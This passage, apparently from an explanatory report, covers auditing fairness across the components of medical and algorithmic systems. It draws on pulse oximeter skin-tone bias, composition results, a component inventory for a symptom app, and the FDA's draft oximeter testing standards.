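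There is some evidence on how far the oximeter's disparity reaches in real hospitals. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used two large intensive care databases to study invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. They estimated what would happen if Black patients had the oxygen measurements expected of otherwise similar White patients and nothing else about them changed:

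Effect = expected outcome for Black patients − expected outcome for the same patients with White patients' oxygen measurements

The effect on how many patients received ventilation was minimal, but the effect on how long they stayed on the ventilator was more pronounced, though its size differed between the databases. Doctors may consider many signs before inserting a tube and rely more on saturation when deciding whether to remove it, but the study did not test that explanation. Its "oxygen measurements" included both SaO2 and SpO2, so the estimated effect would include any real difference in patients' oxygen as well as the device's error. The estimate also relies on an assumed causal diagram, which the data cannot fully check.

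### Errors that cancel

A component's disparity can disappear from a product when another part has the opposite disparity. Suppose the breathing rule missed 9.5% of true cases in group B and still missed 30% in group A. The product would then miss 4.8% of patients at 90% saturation in both groups, and a system-level test on such patients would show no disparity.

The two groups' miss rates would differ at other saturations, even if the breathing rule worked equally well at all of them. At 88%, the product would miss 0.7% of group A and 1.5% of group B. At 91%, it would miss 9.3% of group A and 6.6% of group B. If the hospital switched off the breathing rule because of false alarms, the full 34-point difference would return.

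Wang, Thain and colleagues point out in *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2021) that when two components err in opposite directions, improving only one can make the whole system's disparity worse. For example, if the hospital bought an oximeter with no bias in either group, group B's miss rate would fall to 1.5% while group A's stayed at 4.8%. This repair harms nobody, but a hospital that judged it by the difference between groups would reject it.

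Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, studied a program that predicts whether people are good credit risks, and found that two data-processing steps nearly cancelled a disparity between women and men. The program applies both steps before training its classifier. One compresses the variables into two summary numbers, and the other picks the six variables that score highest as predictors. The disparity, measured as the share of women rated good risks minus the share of men, was −0.117 without these steps, a clear disadvantage for women, and 0.005 with them.

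Biswas and Rajan applied one step at a time and traced the change to the step that selects variables. It switched 3.6% of men but only 1.1% of women from good risk to bad. That 2.5-point gap is much smaller than the overall change of 12 points, so something else must also have contributed. Still, an engineer who examined this step alone would see that it hurts men and might remove it, which could bring back a larger disadvantage for women. Few people would think of such a step as a component. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists other routine choices that can affect groups differently, including how developers fill in missing values.

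### Models trained on the faulty output

The alert applies the same threshold to everyone, but a trained model can treat the same reading differently for different patients. Whether this helps depends mainly on what the model learns to predict.

Suppose a model learns from SpO2 readings paired with blood samples that show who had low oxygen. If it is also given each patient's group, it can learn that a reading of 94% in group B means the same as 92% in group A. Group B's miss rate then falls from 50% to 16%. If nothing in the data distinguishes the groups, the model has to treat a given reading the same way for everyone, which will mostly suit the larger group.

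*A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* (Allen, Mataraso and colleagues, 2020) compared a trained model with older hospital scores on 28,460 intensive care patients. The model predicted death in hospital from age and 13 measurements, including oxygen saturation. The miss rates for White and nonwhite patients differed by 7.4 percentage points under a simple score called MEWS and by 2.3 under the trained model. The difference fell to 1.6 points after the researchers gave more weight in the training data to any combination of race and outcome that was rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated.

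This result suggests that a trained model can have a smaller disparity than a fixed score, but not that the model corrected the oximeter's errors. Standard MEWS does not use oxygen saturation, so its disparity must have come from a source other than the oximeter. The benefit of reweighting is also uncertain because neither of the trained model's differences was statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for the company Dascena, so an independent test would be useful.

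A model trained on blood samples may still leave the disparity in place. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested ways of estimating the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood. With the better of two older equations, the root-mean-square error, calculated in the same way as Arms, was 95.8 mm Hg for Black patients and 91.8 for White patients. With a neural network, it was 88.7 and 84.6. The network reduced the error by about 7 mm Hg in both groups, but the difference between them remained about 4.

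The outcome is worse when the training target also comes from the oximeter. *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning* (2017) describes models that forecast low oxygen during surgery from the previous hour of SpO2 readings. If developers define the event to forecast as a low SpO2, half of the group B patients at 90% in the alert example count as healthy in the training data, and the model learns not to alert for them. Testers who use the same definition will then count the missing alerts as correct and find no disparity, however many patients the model misses. Such a model might appeal most to hospitals with little equipment, since an oximeter can cost as little as $250 and may be the only monitor available, according to the paper. Those hospitals would also have few blood samples that could reveal the error.

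A product that has learned to compensate for a component's bias can perform worse when the supplier removes that bias. Suppose a model has learned to use 94% as group B's threshold, and the supplier then corrects the oximeter's bias. For a group B patient with a true saturation of 95%, the chance of a false alarm rises from 7% to 31%.

### What vital signs reveal about race

A model may not need a race variable to treat groups differently. Velichkovska and colleagues trained models that could predict patients' recorded race from only four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation). The AUC was 0.74 for distinguishing Black from White patients, 0.74 for Black from Hispanic patients and 0.67 for Hispanic from White patients. The AUC for Black and White patients was 0.78 when the researchers matched them on exact age rather than within five years.

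Oximeter readings were the most influential input. The typical reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, although their typical arterial values were almost the same (97.6% and 97.4%). Other measurements also carried some information, since the models still reached 0.64 using only values from invasive instruments. Blood pressure was about equally informative whether it came from an arm cuff or a line in an artery, so the cuff does not seem to be the source. The researchers could not identify the source, but they suggest that the severity score they used for matching may not capture illness equally well in each group, or that hospitals choose patients for arterial lines differently.

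The ability varied with the model type and the patients. Logistic regression, a simpler method, reached only 0.61 for Black and White patients, and the best model did no better than guessing among patients with heart failure. The samples were also small and came from intensive care patients in one country.

The 0.74 overstates the information available for compensation. To estimate whether a reading of 94% is too high, a model needs evidence about the patient's skin besides that reading. Heart rate, breathing rate and cuff blood pressure together gave an AUC of 0.64, which is weak evidence, although patterns across many SpO2 readings might add something. A hospital model with diagnoses, laboratory results and doctors' notes would probably have better evidence, so it might correct for the oximeter even if nobody designed it to.

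The same clues can also do harm. If doctors recorded fewer diagnoses for Black patients who were equally sick, a model trained on those records could learn to predict less illness for them, even if race were left out of the inputs. Velichkovska and colleagues note that leaving out every vital sign that carries racial information would be impractical, because doctors use vital signs in so many decisions. They suggest using recorded race to audit models instead.

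### How equal parts can make an unequal whole

In the alert example, the disparity began in one part. But a product can also have a disparity even when each of its parts passes its own test. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved several results of this kind in *Fairness Under Composition*.

In one of their constructions, a detector catches 75% of true cases in each of two groups. Every patient in group B has a 75% chance of detection. In group A, the detector always catches half of the patients and has a 50% chance of catching each of the others. A component-level test that compares the two averages finds no disparity. If a product runs the detector twice and raises an alert when either run is positive, it catches 1 − 0.25², or 93.75%, of cases in group B. In group A, it catches all of the first half and 75% of the second, which averages 87.5%, so group A's patients are twice as likely as group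 B's to go undetected.

A second try helps less when the same patients keep failing. If m is a patient's chance of being missed in one run, the group's miss rate after two independent runs is

average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

Both groups have an average m of 0.25, so the first term is 0.0625 for each. The variance is zero in group B and 0.0625 in group A, so group A's miss rate is 0.125, twice group B's. To anticipate this, a tester would have to examine variation within each group. For an oximeter, the tester could check whether a group's misses are concentrated in patients with cold fingers or poor circulation.

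Dwork and Ilvento regard this example as something of a technicality, because the second run narrows the range of people's chances from 50%–100% to 75%–100%. They prefer individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of the task have similar chances of each outcome. But a hospital that counts undetected patients would still care that group A has twice as many.

Individual fairness can fail too. If two people have chances p and q of a positive result, two independent tries change the difference between them to

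(p − q)(2 − p − q)

A second try shrinks the difference between two groups' chances of detection when those chances add up to more than 100%, and widens it when they add up to less. If a weak detector catches 30% of one group and 10% of the other, a second try raises the totals to 51% and 19%, and the difference grows from 20 points to 32. Repeating a component therefore has a different effect from adding an independent rule that works equally well for everyone. After enough tries, both chances approach 100% and the difference disappears, but most products do not try that many times.

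Components can also interfere with each other by competing for the same space. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement, and a seller of household goods outbids an employer whenever both want it. The employer bids 40% of the time for each of two equally qualified people. The seller bids 50% of the time for the first person and 20% for the second. The first person sees the job advertisement 20% of the time and the second sees it 32% of the time, although the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing the advertiser at random first, with the same odds for every viewer, and then letting that advertiser decide whether to bid. The website shows fewer advertisements as a result.

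Parts that look unfair alone can also make a fair whole if the designer combines them carefully. The canceling alert rules are a crude example, though they balance at only one saturation. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the system cannot safely establish whether the system is fair.

Drawing on practice at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Fairness On The Ground* that an individual model may be the wrong level at which to impose fairness requirements. A model can apply a content policy equally well to everyone even if the policy itself doesn't account for what some groups experience.

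### When testing each part is enough

Dwork and Ilvento's theorems show that fair components can form an unfair system, but not how often they do. Wang, Thain and their colleagues at Google studied that question in recommender systems, which often rank items by multiplying the scores of several models. Their first example is an invented bookshop that ranks books by multiplying the predicted chance of a click by the predicted rating.

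| Author | Chance of a click | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either score alone puts the books by non-White authors first and last, so each group gets one of the top two places. Ranking by the product of the two scores gives both top places to White authors, because their books' two middling scores have a higher product than one high score and one low score.

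Wang and colleagues then prove conditions under which this cannot happen. The first concerns exposure, meaning how prominently each group's items appear. Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If the logarithms of the component scores and the combined score are symmetrically distributed in each group, their medians equal their means, and means add up. So if the two groups have equal medians on every component, they also have equal medians on the combined score. The four books don't meet this condition because their groups' medians differ once the scores are converted to logarithms.

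The second condition concerns pairwise accuracy, which is how often the system ranks an item the user clicked above an unclicked item from the other group. If each component is equally accurate for both groups, the whole system is too when the components agree on which item in each pair should rank higher, because multiplying their scores then preserves the order, or when their disagreements balance out.

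Real components meet these conditions only roughly, so the researchers tested a large working recommender with three components, one predicting clicks and two predicting satisfaction. Its pairwise accuracy was 0.586 for one group and 0.741 for the other, a difference of 0.155. They simulated repairs by adjusting a component's scores until their distributions matched across the two groups. Repairing one component reduced the difference to between 0.074 and 0.126, depending on the component and the method. Repairing all three reduced it to about 0.022. Some difference remained in the whole system even when the adjustment eliminated the difference within each component.

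The researchers then retrained the actual models. Changing only one left a difference of 0.067 to 0.088, while changing all three separately left 0.013, so the teams could fix most of the problem in this system without coordinating. The components' scores were mostly correlated, which makes the second condition easier to meet. In made-up data where one group's high scores on one component went with low scores on the other, matching both components reduced the exposure gap only from 0.54 to 0.25.

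Other systems may need changes to only one component. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studied a system that searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes an answer. Changing only the reranker, which orders the retrieved documents, reduced the disparity in the system's output. The paper advises against making the same change in the earlier search step, because the search might then leave out relevant documents that no later step could recover.

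## Listing the components and choosing what to compare them against

An audit starts with a list of the product's components. Engineers usually have a diagram of the main ones, but it may omit small parts that came bundled with something else. The symptom app, for example, needs software that detects when the patient has finished speaking, which often comes with the speech recognizer. If this detector treats a long pause as the end, it will cut off patients who pause mid-sentence to search for a word in their second language, and the error will seem to come from the recognizer.

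For each component, the list gives the supplier, the version, the inputs and every place the output goes. Here is an example for the symptom app, with invented details.

| Component | Supplier and version | Inputs | Output goes to | Later use of stored output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-speech detector | Bundled with recognizer, version unknown (asked March 3) | Microphone audio | Recognizer | None |
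| Speech recognizer | Bought, version 4.2 | Audio up to the detected end | Summarizer | Transcripts fine-tune the summarizer |
| Summarizer | Foundation model over an interface, May release, instructions version 14 | Transcript, patient's age | Urgency scorer, nurse's screen, medical record | Summaries train the urgency scorer |
| Urgency scorer | In-house, trained on 2025 logs | Embeddings of the summary | Ranking rule | Monthly report to the practice |
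| Ranking rule | In-house, version 3 | Urgency score, waiting time | Nurse's list | None |
| Nurse | Practice staff | List, summary | Appointments | Decisions label the scorer's training data |

The last column is easy to forget because nothing in it affects today's patients. But the scorer learns from decisions the nurses made while working down a list that the scorer had ordered. If the scorer ranks some patients too low, the nurses reach them late or never, and the next version may learn that such patients are not urgent.

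### Components that the FDA does not review

A medical product can have FDA clearance even though the agency never assessed some of its parts. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) sets out the policy. A function is a distinct purpose of a product, such as storing or analyzing data. A product with one function under review may also contain "other functions" that are not legally medical devices, are exempt from review before sale, or fall under rules the FDA has chosen not to enforce.

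The agency does not review these other functions themselves, but it may assess their effect on the function under review. The manufacturer must determine whether they affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, whether the effect could be harmful. It describes possible harms in its submission, along with any benefits it wants to advertise in the labeling, and keeps the rest of the analysis on file for inspectors.

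The policy includes sample questions that are useful for any inventory, such as whether the other function supplies data for a critical calculation. None of them is about performance across groups of people, so a manufacturer could answer them all and still overlook a disparity. The FDA also mentions software bills of materials, which list the commercial, open-source and custom software in a product. These are a good starting point, but they wouldn't show that the app's summaries later train its urgency scorer.

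An oximeter can be one of these other functions. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), an optical sensor that displays oxygen saturation may avoid review if its maker intends it only for wellness and makes no medical claims. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, but the manufacturer can validate them with its own tests. The FDA says that coverage by this policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. In its draft oximeter guidance, the agency notes that a wellness oximeter may supply data to software that notifies users of a medical event, such as sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep.

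Samsung's watch is built this way. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Sleep Apnea Feature*, the watch computes SpO2 at the wrist and passes it to both a sleep apnea detector, which the agency reviewed, and non-medical apps. The detector looks for drops in SpO2 minute by minute, estimates the number of breathing disruptions per hour, and warns the user if that number is at least 15 on each of two nights. It does not show the user the SpO2 signal or offer a way to share it with a doctor.

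Samsung did test the hidden component separately, comparing the watch's SpO2 readings with arterial blood measurements in people of varied skin tones, but the public summary does not give the results. The detector's design may also help, because it looks for drops in SpO2 and so is not affected by an oximeter that always reads 2 points too high. But the error on dark skin tends to grow as saturation falls. If the watch read 1 point too high at 95% and 3 points too high at 85%, a drop of 10 points would look like a drop of 8.

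The inventory needs version numbers because either part can change. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency cleared version 2.0 of the sleep apnea feature on July 20, 2026. Results for the first version may not apply to the second, and an update to the watch's SpO2 software could change the detector's results even if the detector stays the same.

### Deciding what to test first

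Few companies have the resources to test every component for every group. A component should get higher priority if its errors can do serious harm, if researchers have found disparities in similar components, or if no later step would catch its mistakes. When nobody has compared how a type of component performs across groups, it is safer to assume that a disparity is possible.

In the symptom app, the speech recognizer should probably be audited first. Accents are a well-known source of recognition errors, and one missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a symptom. No one reads the transcript, and the nurse is unlikely to catch its errors because the nurse sees only the summary, which will be fluent whether or not the transcript was correct. The end-of-speech detector is a small part that few people would think to test, but it should also be audited early for the same reasons. The ranking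 rule can be audited later because anyone can read its few lines of arithmetic, although a cutoff in it could enlarge a disparity that began in an earlier component.

### Groups based on the cause of the error

Companies often compare people by race, sex and age because those are the fields in their records. For a component-level test, it is better to ask why the component might fail and then find a measure of that cause. With an oximeter, the suspected cause is melanin in the light's path, and there are several ways to measure or approximate it.

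| Measure | What it records | Weakness for testing a light sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Identity, as the patient or a clerk reports it | Skin color varies widely within each group |
| Fitzpatrick scale | One of six types, originally based on how skin reacts to sun | Relies on judgment and has few categories for dark skin |
| Monk Skin Tone scale | The closest match among ten shades | Depends on the rater, the lighting and the printed chart |
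| Individual typology angle (ITA) | An angle calculated from the color of reflected light | Depends on the instrument and the part of the body |

ITA is the most objective of these, but it doesn't measure melanin directly. Two people with equally dark skin (the same L*) can have different angles if their skin differs in yellowness (b*). With an L* of 40, a b* of 12 gives −40° and a b* of 18 gives −29°. Only the person with a b* of 12 would fall into EXAKT's darkest category (below −30°).

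Under the FDA's draft, researchers would match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk scale and sort people into three groups (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). They would also measure ITA on the forehead and where the sensor's light enters the skin. For a fingertip clip, the second site is the back of the finger just behind the nail, which is closer to the light's path than the back of the hand, the site EXAKT used. They would record race and ethnicity separately, and the agency warns that the Monk scale is not a proxy for either. The draft also recommends excluding people with uneven skin tone at the forehead or sensor site, which makes the measurements cleaner but leaves it unclear how well the device works for those people.

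These recommendations are not yet official policy. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that finishing the guidance was a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October.

Race still belongs in the audit, especially in a system-level test. A patient may receive worse care because of how staff treat them or which hospital they use, and measuring skin color would not reveal that.

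For speech and text, different causes of unequal performance affect different components. Accent is mostly pronunciation, so it mainly affects the speech recognizer. Nationality is a poor stand-in for accent, much as race is for skin color. Better measures include where people grew up, their first language, the age they learned the language they are speaking, and ratings by trained listeners.

Dialect also involves vocabulary and grammar, so it can cause errors in the components that process the transcript. In African American English, "I been had this pain", with stress on "been", means that the pain began long ago. A recognizer could get every word right and the summarizer could still describe the pain as recent. A test that grouped people only by accent and scored only the transcript would miss this error.

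Language affects every component that handles words, and testers should separate people who speak another language to the app from those who speak to it in English as a second language. Literacy has little effect on speech recognition, but it affects what patients type and whether they can read a confirmation screen well enough to notice a mistake. Years of schooling are a rough substitute for a short reading test.

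### A reference standard independent of the component

The reference standard must not depend on the component being tested. Oximeters are checked against arterial blood, and the FDA advises against testing them on the volunteers from the calibration study, because the manufacturer has already fitted the curve to their data. For a speech recognizer, the typist should work from the recording without seeing the machine's transcript, because someone correcting a draft may leave plausible errors in place. Likewise, doctors who judge urgency should listen to the patient rather than read the app's summary.

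Dependence is harder to spot inside a composite outcome. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which hospitals use to define sepsis, rates six organ systems from 0 to 4. The respiratory part is supposed to use the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Prognostic Accuracy of SpO2-based Respiratory Sequential Organ Failure Assessment*, found that this measurement was missing for 56% of 15,119 emergency patients with suspected infection. One of the substitutes they tested uses SpO2 instead:

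| SpO2 | Respiratory points |
|---|---|
| Above 94% | 0 |
| Above 90%, up to 94% | 1 |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | 2 |
| 85% or less | 3 |

Patients receiving oxygen or ventilation get one more point. The substitute worked well for predicting death in hospital. The total score had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.806 for the usual method. But the study did not compare patients by race or skin tone.

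Suppose a hospital uses this score to test the oxygen alert from the earlier examples, which fires at an SpO2 of 92% or less and relies on an oximeter that reads 2 points too high in group B. The hospital has no blood samples, so it counts a patient as a true case when SpO2 earns at least 2 respiratory points, which means a reading of 90% or less. These are the results for patients whose true saturation is 88%:

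| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as true cases by the score | 84% | 50% |
| Miss rate among those the score counts | 0% | 0% |
| Miss rate judged by SaO2 | 2% | 16% |

Any reading low enough to earn 2 points also sets off the alert, so the alert always catches the patients the score counts. The test therefore shows perfect detection in both groups, even though half of these group B patients are not counted. Adding the other five organ systems would make the problem less obvious but would not remove it, because a falsely high reading could still lower a patient's total by a point and keep it below the sepsis threshold.

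The usual scoring method has a related weakness, because researchers generally treat a missing arterial measurement as normal. This is reasonable for most patients. In the data from Jeong and colleagues, 1.4% of patients without the measurement died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of those with it. But if a falsely high SpO2 leads doctors not to draw blood, the patient still gets a normal oxygen score. To catch this, an auditor can trace each measurement used in the outcome back to the inventory and ask who decided whether to take it.

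A label can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the component. Bakalar and colleagues cite an algorithm that predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients tended to incur lower costs than White patients with the same needs, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have understated how sick they were. Human judgments can also mislead if labelers are stricter with some groups. Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to estimate the threshold that labelers apply to each group, but this requires some cases where the right answer is known from another source.

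### Small groups and missing data

Samsung's trial compared the watch's warnings with overnight studies in a sleep laboratory. The table gives the watch's sensitivity and its specificity, the share of people without moderate to severe sleep apnea who got no warning.

| Skin tone (Fitzpatrick type) | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1–2) | 116 | 74.1% | 94.8% |
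| Medium (3–4) | 245 | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Dark (5–6) | 109 | 87.5% | 90.9% |

The trial cannot establish whether the watch detects apnea better on dark skin or light skin, although its measured sensitivity was higher on dark skin. The percentages imply that it caught 28 of 32 true cases in the dark-skin group and 43 of 58 in the light-skin group, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 71% to 97% and 61% to 85%. The FDA acknowledges that the groups were too small for conclusive comparisons. Even if a product misses none of 30 true cases, its real miss rate could still be about 10%.

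Overlapping groups are even smaller. If 15% of a hospital's patients have dark skin and 20% have poor circulation in the fingers, about 3% will have both, assuming the two are unrelated. Among 1,000 patients that is 30 people, and if a tenth of them have low oxygen, the test has only three true cases. Yet this combination produced the worst readings in the laboratory. Results can look acceptable for each characteristic alone but not for the two together. Bakalar and colleagues cite a similar example from face analysis, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that an IBM gender classifier did poorly on dark-skinned people, especially dark-skinned women.

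Testing every combination is likely to produce false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons, each carrying the usual 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance where a disparity would have a plausible cause, and to recruit enough people for each. Statistical models can make the estimate for a small group more stable by using data from similar groups, but they may pull a real disparity toward the average.

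Many products have no demographic data. The best solution is usually to recruit a separate test sample and either ask people which group they belong to or measure the cause of the difference directly, as with ITA. Guessing a person's group from a name or address is cheaper, but wrong guesses can hide part of the difference between groups. If 20% of the people assigned to each group in the alert example belonged to the other, the miss rates at a true saturation of 90% would appear to be about 23% and 43% instead of 16% and 50%, and the difference would shrink from 34 points to 20.

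That calculation assumes that mistakes in assigning groups are unrelated to the component's errors. The assumption would fail if auditors inferred race with a model like the one Velichkovska and colleagues trained on vital signs. SpO2 was that model's most influential input, so the oximeter's errors would affect which group people were assigned to. Some people will also decline to answer, perhaps including those who struggle most with forms, so auditors should report them as a separate group instead of dropping them.

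### When fairness measures disagree

Even with good data, which group fares worst may depend on the measure. In Samsung's trial, people with light skin had the most missed cases and people with medium skin had the most false alarms. The summary defends lower sensitivity in groups where sleep apnea is less common, saying that higher specificity there improves overall accuracy. This may reduce total errors, but it doesn't help light-skinned users with sleep apnea, about a quarter of whom the watch missed.

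Some disagreements are unavoidable. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups, but 20% of one group has the condition and only 5% of the other. The chance that a warning is correct is

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

This comes to 67% in the first group and 30% in the second. The test has the same error rates in both groups, but its warnings are much less reliable in the second. When prevalence differs, no imperfect test can have both equal error rates and equally reliable warnings, except in trivial cases such as a test that catches nobody.

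The claim that fairness measures disagree almost everywhere has less support. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tested two face recognition models and reported high scores on a new disagreement index, where 0 means perfect agreement. One model scored from 1.10 to 1.14. But the groups were based on the first letters of people's names, not on any demographic trait. In the printed group results, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order. Applying the index to those results gives about 0.02 if low accuracy counts as bad, and 0.91 if the formula mistakenly treats high accuracy like a high error rate. That mistake could explain much of the apparent disagreement, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the printed results use a different decision threshold from the reported index.

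EXAKT is better evidence because an auditor could have drawn three different conclusions from its readings. The oximeters performed worse on dark skin when judged by missed cases, better when judged by false alarms, and no differently when judged by root-mean-square error (Arms).

Bakalar and colleagues recommend listing a system's harms and benefits for each group, deciding openly which matter most, and then measuring whether the system achieves that balance. For the symptom app, a missed emergency is far worse than an unnecessary call, so the miss rate among urgent patients should come first. Bakalar and colleagues also compare people right at the decision threshold, checking what share of each group truly has the condition. In the alert example, a reading of 92% corresponds to a true saturation of roughly 92% in group A and 90% in group B, so group B's patients have to be sicker before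 the alert fires. Auditors should write down their chosen measure and its pass mark before they see the results, because with enough measures to choose from they could support almost any conclusion.

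## Testing the component on its own

Once auditors have chosen a component, the groups to compare and a reference standard, they can test the component on its own. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on pulse oximeters describes such a test in detail, with limits on both overall error and the difference between groups. Most of the design would suit other components, but testers should avoid copying its weaknesses.

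### The study the FDA proposes

The FDA recommends a laboratory study in which at least 150 healthy adults breathe low-oxygen air. The study should produce at least 3,000 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 readings, an average of 20 to 24 per person, at saturations from 70 to 100%. At least 30% of the pairs should come from each of three bands (70 to 80%, 80 to 90% and 90 to 100%), so a manufacturer can't collect most of its data at high saturations, where oximeters do best.

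Each of the three Monk skin-tone groups should supply at least 25% of the participants, or 38 people out of 150. The 2013 guidance allowed as few as two dark-skinned volunteers. Men and women should each make up at least 40% of every group. At least half of the darkest group should also have an individual typology angle (ITA) of −50° or lower on the forehead, which stops a manufacturer from filling that group with people at its lighter edge.

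The main advantage over hospital records is that every volunteer goes through the same range of saturations, so researchers can compare groups at equal SaO2 without worrying that one group was sicker.

The FDA also wants the analysis to include everyone who enrolled and every attempted pair of readings, even those where the oximeter gave no valid value. Otherwise, an oximeter that gave no reading on difficult fingers would score better than one that gave a slightly wrong reading. Manufacturers should report what share of each skin-tone group tolerated the full descent to 70%, because a group whose members often stopped early would have fewer readings at the saturations where errors are largest.

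### The pass marks

An oximeter has to meet three criteria.

| Measure | SaO2 of 70–85% | SaO2 above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Arms, all participants together | Below 3 points over the whole range | Below 3 points over the whole range |
| Largest difference in bias between two Monk groups | Below 3.5 points | Below 1.5 points |
| Difference in bias per 100-point change in ITA at the sensor | Below 3.5 points | Below 1.5 points |

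The hypothetical oximeter in the pooled Arms example had no bias in group A, a bias of 2 points in group B, and an Arms of 2.14. It would meet the first criterion but fail the second at saturations above 85%.

The third criterion uses each person's measured skin color instead of a group. In the simplest version, analysts plot each error against the person's ITA, fit a straight line and multiply its slope by 100. If readings rise by 0.012 points for every degree of darker skin, the difference is 1.2 points over 100 degrees. This result doesn't depend on where the boundary between medium and dark skin lies, but a straight line can understate an effect that appears mainly in the darkest skin. The group comparison somewhat reduces that risk.

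The limits are looser at low saturations because oximeters are less accurate there. In *Performance of Wearable Pulse Oximetry During Controlled Hypoxia Induction*, a Masimo fingertip oximeter's Arms rose from 1.53 to 4.57 points as SaO2 fell from 100 to 60%, and an Apple Watch's rose from 2.27 to 7.26.

### Why the estimate alone is not enough

A study of 150 people gives only an estimate of the difference that a manufacturer would find if it could test everyone. The FDA therefore asks for the 95% confidence interval around the estimate to lie inside the limit, which statisticians call an equivalence margin. The upper end of the interval is

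Upper limit = estimated difference + 1.96 × standard error

where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study with new volunteers. Here are four possible results at saturations above 85%, where the margin is 1.5 points.

| Estimated difference | Standard error | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
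| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | No |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.5 to 2.5 | No | No |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the dangerous one because a manufacturer could truthfully report "no significant difference between skin tones" when the real difference might be 2.5 points. The usual significance test assumes that there is no difference unless the data contradict this. Data from a small or noisy study seldom do, so manufacturers benefit from collecting less data. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the report of a Lancet Global Health commission, points out that studies under the 2013 guidance were too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is too large, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise.

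The same problem arises in hospital research. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three oximeters and found small differences related to skin pigmentation, but the estimates were highly uncertain. The paper concludes that its data do not demonstrate a skin-tone bias but cannot entirely exclude a small one. That conclusion is fair, but a hospital that read only the first half might mistake it for evidence of equal performance.

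The standard error depends mostly on the number of people. For two groups of equal size it is

SE = √[2 × (variance between people + variance within a person ÷ readings per person) ÷ people per group]

Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier examples, made up of 1.2 points between people and 1.6 within each person. Also suppose each person supplies 10 readings above 85%. With 38 people per group, the standard error is 0.30. Doubling the readings from each person reduces it only to 0.29, while doubling the number of people reduces it to 0.21. Reaching 0.20 takes 85 people per group.

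An oximeter with a small real disparity may therefore need a larger study than one with no disparity. With 38 people per group, an oximeter has a 92% chance of passing this comparison if its true difference is 0.5 points, but only a 39% chance if the difference is 1.0. With 85 people per group, the chance of passing with a difference of 1.0 rises to 71%.

### How 24 participants became 150

In November 2022, a panel of outside advisers told the FDA that prescription oximeters performed differently on dark and light skin and that this put patients at risk. The panel wanted a standard way to assess skin color and a lower Arms limit. The agency issued its discussion paper a year later and returned to the panel in February 2024 with a plan for 24 participants. According to the minutes, FDA's *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024), the agency explained that 24 people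 gave enough statistical power for an oximeter with an Arms of 2.5 or less.

Several panelists thought this was too few. Karla Ballman, a biostatistician at the Mayo Clinic, noted that a study might have enough power with 24 people overall but not with six in each category. Under the assumptions above, six people per group would give a standard error of 0.75, and even an oximeter with no disparity would usually fail. Eleven months later, the FDA's draft raised the minimum to 150.

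Manufacturers disagreed. Steven Barker, chief science officer at Masimo, proposed cutting the Arms limit from 3 to 2. Sam Ajizian of Medtronic, another large manufacturer, supported bigger samples but wanted more research before the FDA set any limit on differences in bias. The FDA kept the Arms limit at 3 but made it harder to meet by requiring statistical proof. An FDA statistician said that under the 24-person plan, an oximeter would need a true Arms of about 2.1 to 2.5 to have an 80% chance of passing.

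The larger number brought new objections. In the medical journal JAMA in March 2025, Michael Lipnick of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues called the draft a significant improvement but argued that no single sample size suits every oximeter, because accuracy varies so much between models. Few laboratories can run these studies, so perhaps only one or two manufacturers could do so soon. Prices might rise, and big companies might test new models instead of the ones hospitals already own. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* describes the JAMA article at length.

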